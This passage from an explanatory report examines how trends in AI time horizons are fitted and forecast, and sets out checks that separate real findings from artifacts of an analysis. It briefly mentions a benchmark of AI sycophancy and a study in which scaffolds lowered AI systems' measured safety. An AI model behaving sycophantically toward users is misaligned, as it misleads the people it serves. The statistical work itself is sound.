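| Simplest hyperbola, h = a/(b − d) | 6 seconds |

METR also rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in data from the early part of an S-curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling, as with the four invented scores near the start of this report. The second is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

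### How the start date and the tasks change the doubling time

Growth can be roughly exponential over six years even if its rate changes during that time. A line fitted to the whole period gives an average rate, which may differ from the rate given by a line fitted only to recent AI systems.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, METR's original suite | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
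| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| June 2023 to February 2026, WeirdML | 4.8 months | 5.7 times |

The first three rows are METR's estimates. Moving the start date to 2024 roughly halved the doubling time, and changing the tasks shortened it by another fifth. The change of tasks alone raises the forecast growth in horizons over two years from about 100-fold to about 300-fold.

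Changing the tasks can change the slope of the trend line because it doesn't change every AI system's horizon by the same factor. For example, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the original suite and about 4 minutes on the new one. Lowering an early point like this makes the line steeper. Errors in the first fit can also make it steeper, as did the regularization mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March.

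Short periods also contain few AI systems, so one release can change the estimate. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. METR's estimate of 109 days for the whole period since 2024 is shorter than both, at least partly because it includes stronger AI systems released later in 2025.

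The last row of the table comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems and a language model's predictions of how long they would take humans. Its 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.8 to 5.8 months. Its estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. The estimates from the two sets of tasks therefore differ more in the length of the horizons than in how fast they are growing.

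### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025):

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the date of the inflection point, after which growth in minutes per month starts to slow. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues put the inflection at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

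They had newer data than METR's first paper, but they also fitted the trend by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself. METR fits its exponential trend by minimizing the squared error in the horizon's logarithm. The table shows how much two errors count under each criterion.

| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high for GPT-2 (20 seconds instead of 2) | 0.09 | 5.3 |
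| 10% too high for GPT-5 (2 h 31 min instead of 2 h 17 min) | 188 | 0.009 |

When the curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as a tenfold error on GPT-2. The last few AI systems therefore determine almost the whole curve, which would be the same if the first few had almost any horizon under a minute.

Fitting the trend by squared error in minutes gives the most weight to recent models, which someone who cares only about recent progress might not mind. But those models also have the largest errors in minutes. METR's error bars are roughly a factor of two in each direction, which is a couple of seconds for GPT-2 and about two hours for GPT-5. A statistician would normally give the points with the largest errors the least weight. Logarithms suit these errors better because a factor of two counts the same everywhere.

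Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the curves were fitted by minimizing different quantities. If the errors are in squared minutes, as their size suggests, missing one of the 15 systems by 71 minutes would be enough to produce the exponential's figure.

The inflection date also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July, before and after the inflection on 6 June. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. A curve that passes between those two values at the inflection levels off between 3 hours 4 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes.

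METR had already published a longer horizon than that. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That measurement alone couldn't rule out the ceiling, because its confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and even the lowest of Barry's noise-corrected estimates was above 5 hours. By November 2026, the longest measured horizon was about eight times the implied ceiling.

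The fitted curve was wrong within months, but that doesn't rule out S-curves with much higher ceilings. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a forecast, and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. An inflection point that moves from the far future to the recent past does show fragility, but it would be stronger evidence against METR's trend if the fit had used logarithms.

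### Growth from successive technologies

Ge and colleagues also fitted a curve with two components, which doesn't have the same weakness:

h = c₁·B·(1 + c₂·R)

B is the base system's ability, and R is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches an AI system to work through a problem step by step before answering. B and R each follow their own S-curve over time, and R is zero for systems without this training. Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to the passes and fails on METR's tasks, so the longest horizons didn't dominate the estimates.

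Apparently exponential growth may be a series of S-curves. On this view, base systems improved quickly and then slowed, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the total rising. If no further technology takes over, the total would level off.

Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first and then more slowly as each component levels off. In this simplified version, the percentage growth rate can only fall, which doesn't match the faster growth since 2024. Growth can speed up in the fitted formula because reasoning adds little to the term 1 + c₂·R until c₂·R is reasonably large.

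The estimated inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date is an extrapolation, more than six months after the last AI system in the data, so there were no horizons around it from which to estimate a ceiling. Under the formula, each component can at most double after its inflection, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold from June 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will pass that limit in January 2027.

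The evidence here for S-curves over other shapes is weak. Two S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 512 for flexible splines and 2,875 for two exponentials. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors on the same data they had used for fitting. They again measured the errors in the horizon itself, so the newest AI systems dominate the comparison even though they didn't dominate the fit.

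### Four shapes with nearly equal scores

Moss compared four trends using the same item-response model that gave such different 80% horizons for typical and random tasks. In this model, each AI system's ability is a smooth function of its release date plus a random deviation for that system. Task difficulty is linear in the logarithm of the time a human takes, so a straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. The other three trends were a quadratic and a power law, which both accelerate, and a curve that levels off.

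All four fits had a Brier score of 0.067. Moss also compared the probabilities each fit gave to results left out of the data, summing their logarithms. The best and worst totals differed by about 6 points, or about 3 when Moss added METR's older measurements.

The forecasts were much further apart. These are Moss's average dates for 80% horizons:

| Trend | Threshold | Typical tasks | Random tasks |
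|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 month | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Even mix of the two accelerating curves | 125 years | June 2030 | April 2031 |
| Saturating | Either | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has used it as one possible marker of an AI system that can automate coding. Going from a month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, an exponential that reached one month in February 2029 would reach 125 years in about August 2032, two years later than the accelerating curves.

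Equal scores are not very surprising, because leave-one-out tests usually drop one result at a time, such as one AI system's record on one task. The system's other results then determine its ability quite well, whatever the trend is. The shape of the trend matters much more when the test drops a whole AI system, and most of all when it drops every system released after a certain date. So Moss's scores mainly show that all four fits describe existing AI systems well. The scores could not have distinguished between the trends unless one of them was badly wrong.

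Thomas Kwa suggested using the data back to 2019, and expected an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss tried this, and the curves' scores were still close. But including the older AI systems revealed a kink in the trend that none of the smooth curves fit easily.

### Testing for a change of speed around 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trends on later releases instead. It compared eight curves on four measures of progress:

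- METR's 50% horizons on Time Horizon 1.1, in logarithms
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML

The researchers fitted each curve to the AI systems released up to a cutoff date and used it to predict the later ones. They then moved the cutoff forward by one release and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first cutoff was January 2024. They scored the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

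On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning systems started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. Because the METR data were on a logarithmic scale, a line twice as steep means half the doubling time.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so the researchers also ran the tests on daily values interpolated between releases. They ran them again using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conclusions held each time.

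This is better evidence of acceleration than a close fit to past data, but it doesn't show what kind of acceleration it was. For each measure, several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. In the two-line model, growth switched once to a faster exponential and could stay there, while on a hyperbolic curve it keeps speeding up until the horizon becomes infinite. Over six months, the two predictions differ too little to show which is right.

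The two-line version also benefits from hindsight, because nobody drawing the trend in early 2024 could have known that reasoning systems would need their own line. The test cannot show that reasoning caused the change, because developers were also using more computing power to run their AI systems and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts.

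WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It allows an AI system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a change in speed would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

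### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of continuing acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timeline forecast gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take:

T·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T·(1 − 0.9^n)

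This never exceeds 10T, however large n gets. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from three starting points.

| Starting horizon | Exponential, 4-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 minute | 53 months | 30 months |
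| 1 second | 77 months | 35 months |

On the accelerating curve, a starting horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the result by only 13 months. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in June 2025 that the formula makes the horizon infinite within a few years almost regardless of what AI systems can do today, so the measurements have little effect on the forecast. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past horizons poorly and that the forecasters hadn't justified its shape.

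The forecasters acknowledged some errors but defended acceleration on conceptual grounds. They argued that an AI system able to do everything a person can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

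Cotra similarly argues that someone debugging a program for an hour can't easily divide the work, but people routinely break a year-long project into pieces and write down how they fit together. If very long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

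These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show when it should start or support a figure of 10% over, say, 3% or 20%. With 3%, the horizon would become infinite after about 33 times the length of the first doubling, instead of 10 times.

Later measurements can test the original curve's predictions. A commenter on tdo's post read the accelerating line as giving an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. In February 2026, METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 1 hour 10 minutes, and Barry's alternative curves gave at most about double that. If METR's figure is right, AI systems were almost two doublings short of the line. This is evidence against the curve's dates, but a curve that accelerates later or more gently could still be right.

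### The 2026 measurements

By early 2026, AI models were starting to exceed what METR's test suite could measure. METR had built Time Horizon 1.1 because most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. But Cotra notes that the new suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

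In METR's update of 20 November 2026, which used longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. They also report that public AI systems reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This fits neither of METR's earlier estimates exactly. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, one can calculate what different doubling times would have given by the date of the update:

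| Doubling time | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (about 7 months) | 8 hours |
| 135 days | 26 hours |
| 109 days | 55 hours |
| 89 days | 137 hours |

The comparison with 27 hours is rough, because the new suite has different tasks and METR's fitted lines don't all pass through 59 minutes. But even a twofold error would not make the 7-month trend fit, and the 89-day trend's projection looks about five times too high. The pace Greenblatt had estimated for the first part of 2025 comes closest.

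Something similar happened with Cotra's forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. In November, the 27-hour estimate made the January forecast look better than the revised one. But the revised guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the new tasks are harder, so the estimate doesn't quite settle which forecast was better.

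Forecasts of a sudden leap have done worse. In the same August 2025 post, ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant 8-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes.

Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is harder to say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence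 that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The public horizons don't show growth becoming twice as fast. If horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024 and growth had then become twice as fast, they would now be doubling about every 45 days. But the two results concern different AI systems, periods and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

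*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. The central estimates of the internal horizons are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. Naam also converts ECI scores into a METR-style 80% horizon for September 2026 and gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

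A gap this large is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job an AI system can take over. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because a constant ratio between the horizons on two kinds of task leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October is more relevant to the trend, but four months is about one doubling time. The 26.7-hour figure was itself converted from one measure to another. Naam also lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. If more than a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible as stated, even a perfect AI system would have no 80% horizon.

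METR's new tests suggest a similar limit. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The 3.6-month doubling time describes work that can be checked, and it can't be assumed to hold for work that depends on judgment.

Even for checkable tasks, we can't yet tell from the measurements whether growth will stay exponential, level off or accelerate. The table starts all three curves at 27 hours. The exponential and the S-curve have the same initial growth rate, and the accelerating curve's is slightly different. Its first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve's ceiling of 1,000 hours is arbitrary.

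| Months after November 2026 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 230 hours | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 18 | 490 hours | 860 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 24 | 760 hours | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |

With error bars of a factor of two, the accelerating curve would stand out from the exponential after about a year and a half, and the S-curve somewhat later. By then METR would need single tasks that take people many hundreds of hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. If most projects of that length can be divided in the same way, as Cotra suspects, there may be few suitable tasks for telling the curves apart.

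## Checks that separate a finding from an artifact of the fit

Most of the disputes over emergent abilities, scaling laws and time horizons began when someone outside the original team changed one choice in an analysis and reran it. The original researchers could usually have made the same change before publishing. Eight checks would have exposed most of the problems. Each one tests only part of an analysis, so a finding that passes one can still fail another.

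### Scoring the same outputs another way

The easiest check is to rescore the same AI outputs with a second metric that is about as defensible as the first. If a jump or difference disappears, as GPT-3's jump in arithmetic did under token edit distance, the first metric produced it.

The results of safety tests can also depend on the metric. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading AI systems with and without scaffolds, which are programs that break up a task or coordinate several calls to a system. A language model judged whether the systems had refused requests. Using a keyword search instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

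Such a disagreement doesn't show which metric is wrong. A keyword search is cruder than a judge that reads the whole answer, so this result is stronger evidence against keyword searches than against the findings. One way to decide between the metrics is to read a random sample of the outputs by hand.

Rescoring also can't show how asking the questions differently would have changed the results, because the outputs themselves would have been different. Gringras gave five AI systems the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, they scored 19.6 percentage points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 9.2 points worse on MMLU. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

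### Running every defensible specification

Changing one choice at a time can miss results that depend on a combination of choices. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed a multiverse analysis to address this. Researchers list the reasonable options at each step of preparing the data, discard combinations whose options contradict each other, and run the same analysis on the dataset that each remaining combination produces.

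"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" reanalyzed a psychology study that had linked women's religiosity to their fertility and relationship status, with a p-value of 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) The paper repeated the analysis for all 120 consistent combinations of five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Only 7 combinations produced a significant result, and about 6 would be expected to do so if there were no effect.

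The results of a second study were less clear. For social attitudes, 49% of 210 combinations were significant. A grid of the results showed that significance depended largely on how Steegen et al. classed women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The result was almost always significant when these women counted as single and almost never when they counted as in a relationship. The best remedy was therefore a clearer question about relationship status rather than a better statistical test.

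In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method that also covers the choice of statistical model. They include a specification if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't redundant. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) count as one option. They then plot the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate shown below it.

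Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 (about 2%) were significant. Critics of the original study had each proposed a different correction, but there was little need to decide between them because changing almost any arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant.

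Researchers have not agreed on what share of specifications a finding must survive. Extreme bounds analysis, an older method from economics, finds the smallest and largest estimates, and its strictest form accepts a result only if it is significant in every specification. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes readings of a multiverse that focus on the estimates from those that focus on the specifications, and reports that scholars tend to prefer the second. The second is usually more useful for AI findings too. For example, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of 1.5 between reasonable curves, and it is more helpful to know that failures on easy tasks cause much of this variation than to know its size.

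The number of specifications can also make a multiverse look more authoritative than it is. *IPMAN* cites one with 3.6 billion specifications, whose results seemed to show that political science research lacks robustness. But a large multiverse may consist mostly of poor analyses. In an example from Del Giudice and Gangestad, there are five decisions, each with one sound option out of three, so only 0.4% of the combinations are sound throughout. If those combinations all show a strong effect and the rest show none, the median estimate is zero.

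Leaving out specifications can also mislead. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, note that analysts' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale, so two careful people may list different specifications. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a handwritten list reflects one analyst's idea of which analyses are sound, and uses AI agents to produce a wider range. In its study of immigration and welfare, analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country were much less likely to reach a positive conclusion (odds ratio 0.11), while those that used the number arriving were much more likely to (odds ratio 5.3). Because these are different quantities, the two groups of analyses may be answering different questions, and the gap between them may not be a sign of fragility.

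### Fitting data with a known answer

Analysts can also invent data for which they know the right answer, run their whole analysis on it, and check whether they get that answer. The invented data should have the same number of tasks, the same number of runs and about as much noise as the real data. If the analysis gives the wrong answer on the invented data, they can't trust it on the real data. This is how Czech and colleagues found that fitting a parabola can misestimate the best model size.

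For example, suppose scores follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 40 and are 1.00, 2.08, 4.19 and 8.00 at times 0 to 3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these scores gives a doubling time of 1.00 and matches every score to within 3%. The fit recovers the recent growth rate correctly, but it predicts a score of 263 at time 8, when the true score is 37.

Testing the method on data without the claimed effect is just as important. Suppose someone reports that growth is levelling off, on the grounds that an S-curve fits better than an exponential. The analyst can simulate exponential growth with random errors and fit both curves. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, they bend the points downwards about as often as upwards, so the S-curve will fit better in about half the simulations. A better fit is therefore evidence of a ceiling only if the improvement is larger than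 the simulations usually produce.

One error can be enough to create a low ceiling. If the true scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8 but the last one is measured as 6, this curve passes exactly through the last three measurements:

h = 8 / (1 + 9·3^(−t))

It gives 0.8 at time 0, which is also close to the measured score of 1. But its ceiling is 8, while the exponential that produced the true scores reaches 256 at time 8.

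With real data, researchers can sometimes remove an effect by shuffling. Simonsohn and colleagues randomly reassigned the hurricanes' names, which removes any real link between names and deaths but leaves everything else about the storms unchanged. Running all 1,728 specifications on many shuffled datasets shows how many significant results to expect by chance. This works even if some individual tests give too many false positives, as long as any storm could equally well have received any of the names. Shuffling AI systems' release dates would be less informative, because it would test whether there is any trend, which nobody doubts, and not whether the trend is exponential.

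Synthetic data can't reveal a problem that the simulation leaves out. If an analyst simulates independent runs and then calculates confidence intervals that assume independence, the intervals will look fine even if the real runs are dependent. Comparing the simulated data with the real data can reveal the problem. Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison and found that AI systems' repeated runs on a task agree much more often than independent runs would.

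### Predicting tasks the fit hasn't seen

A flexible curve can fit its own data closely by following the noise. Scoring its predictions on held-out data reveals this.

The scoring rule must be proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score for a single attempt is (1 − q)² if the AI system passes and q² if it fails, where q is the predicted probability of a pass. If the system passes 70% of attempts at a type of task, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. The table compares this score with those for other forecasts and other rules. Lower is better in every column.

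| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores are both best at 70%, so they are proper. Absolute error keeps improving as the forecast becomes more extreme, so an analyst who used it would tend to choose an overconfident curve.

Two proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect curves is better. The log score, for instance, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than some others do. Nguyen and Fithian used a Murphy diagram to address this. Any proper score for passes and fails is a weighted mixture of simpler scores, one for each success rate at which someone might set a horizon, and the diagram plots them all. If one curve does better at every success rate, it scores better under every proper score. Their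 flexible curves came close to doing better at every success rate above 40%.

The choice of data to hold out depends on what the curve is meant to predict. METR wanted to predict success on new kinds of task, so it held out whole families of tasks. An analyst who wants to predict how a new AI system will perform should hold out whole systems. If a simpler curve predicts the held-out data equally well, neither the extra complexity nor any conclusion that depends on it is justified.

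Good predictions within the range of the data don't justify extrapolation. METR's suite stops at 30 hours, so holding out task families from it can't show whether a curve is accurate at 300 hours.

### Predicting later results from earlier ones

Analysts can back-test an extrapolation by fitting the trend to AI systems released before a cutoff date and predicting the later ones, as Epoch AI did. If the predictions repeatedly miss in the same direction, the trend is probably wrong.

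A back-test may be too short to distinguish between the candidate curves. The table shows when later results could distinguish the exponential from the S-curve with a ceiling of 40, if each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

| Time | Exponential | S-curve | Ratio | Independent measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.15 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 21.3 | 1.50 | 3 |
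| 6 | 64 | 28.4 | 2.26 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 36.7 | 6.98 | 1 |

A single measurement is enough to tell the curves apart only from time 6 onward. Averaging n independent measurements on a logarithmic scale reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2^(1/√n), so three measurements would be enough at time 5. But it would take 25 at time 4, so a back-test that ended there with one measurement would seem to confirm whichever curve the analyst had chosen.

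The last column is optimistic for time horizons, because measurements of different AI systems on the same tasks aren't independent. Any errors in the tasks' human times affect all of these measurements, so testing more systems on the same suite won't average those errors out.

Hindsight can also weaken a back-test. An analyst who already knows the later results may choose a curve that predicts them, so the back-test partly measures fit rather than prediction. Results that arrive after publication avoid this problem. Such results soon contradicted the S-curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted to METR's data. Even a forecast that has been accurate for years can fail if the process behind it changes.

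### Resampling related results together

A finding may seem more certain than it is because the analyst treated related results as independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and an AI system that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct for this. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from sampling, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With n independent questions, it is the square root of the variance of the scores divided by n. When questions come in clusters, the formula becomes:

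clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²)·Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If an AI system tends to get whole clusters right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's AI systems:

| Test | Related questions | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error |
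|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | Same math problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, the correct standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H the correction hardly mattered, so analysts need to calculate it for each test.

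Clustering can also change conclusions about which AI system is better. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) asked whether leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. Kotawala required an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one, which means the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Among the top ten systems on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbors fell short of this standard, and 6 fell short after Kotawala accounted for clustering by subject.

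In another of Kotawala's examples, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 0.46 percentage points apart on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions. One standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the choice of test.

More attempts at each question can't replace more questions. Miller divides the variance of the average score into two parts:

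variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n

K is the number of attempts per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Extra attempts reduce only the second. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and unlimited attempts can reduce it by at most two-thirds. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does these calculations using decades-old statistical methods.

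Analysts can bootstrap quantities that have no simple formula, such as time horizons. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a clustered bootstrap redraws whole clusters and keeps everything in them. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the items within each cluster, which makes it more conservative. METR runs its hierarchical bootstrap separately for each AI system.

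Separate intervals are fine for describing one system but can mislead when people compare two. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a suite that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both horizons, and their errors are correlated. If two estimates each have a standard error of 1, their difference has a standard error of 1.41 when the errors are independent but only 1.00 when the correlation is 0.5. Two intervals can therefore overlap even though the difference is clear. To get an interval for a doubling time, the analyst should redraw the tasks once, refit every system's horizon to those tasks, refit the trend, and repeat.

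Carrying measurement uncertainty through to a forecast can greatly widen its interval, but the interval doesn't account for the chance that the fitted curve has the wrong form. Suppose an analyst fits an exponential to the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, each uncertain by a factor of two. The 95% interval for the fitted curve at time 8 runs from about 33 to 2,000. If the scores are uncertain by a factor of only 1.5, the interval shrinks to between 77 and 850, which excludes the S-curve's value of 37. The more precise measurements don't make the exponential any more likely to be right. Resampling doesn't fix this, because the analyst still fits an exponential to every redrawn dataset.

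### Removing the most influential results

Some conclusions depend on a few data points. An influence analysis looks for the smallest set of points whose removal would change the conclusion.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and vote for the better one. The site calculates a score, θ, for each system from the Bradley–Terry formula:

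probability that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. The researchers instead used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two systems.
3. Remove the votes with the largest effect in the chosen direction, up to a fixed share of the total.
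4. Refit the scores and check whether the ranking has changed.

Removing two votes swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of these systems had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was far more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%.

The last step confirms that each reported change is real, so failing the check proves that a ranking is fragile. Passing doesn't prove that a ranking is robust, because the second step is approximate and can miss a fragile one.

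A fragile ranking often just means that two systems are nearly tied. If one beats the other by 501 votes to 499, removing two votes erases its lead, but the typical sampling error is about 16 votes, so the lead was already weak evidence that it is better. The ranking may still be correct, and the check doesn't justify deleting the votes. Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in rankings based on bootstrapped confidence intervals, which suggests that publishing intervals doesn't fully solve the problem.

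Influence also depends on which conclusion the analyst is checking. For example, the five unusual runs in the Chinchilla data strongly affected one fitted constant but not the exponent for dividing a compute budget. An influence analysis should therefore measure the effect on the number people will use.

This check won't detect a small bias that affects most of the data. If voters generally prefer longer answers, the bias doesn't come from a handful of votes, so a ranking that rewards length will pass.

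### Fixing the analysis in advance and releasing the data

All these checks involve choices, and an analyst who has seen the results may favor the options that support them. Researchers can limit this by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses, metrics and analysis plan before they collect the data.

Gringras preregistered the main scaffolding study and specified that average effects within 2 percentage points of zero would count as equivalent to no effect. In 60,112 evaluations, two of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points each. With so much data, even these small effects were statistically significant. Without a margin set in advance, a researcher could have presented them as either worrying or negligible. The third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and often drops the answer options, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

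After registering the plan, Gringras realized that its sycophancy questions didn't measure sycophancy. Gringras added a new test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Readers can judge that change because the original plan is public.

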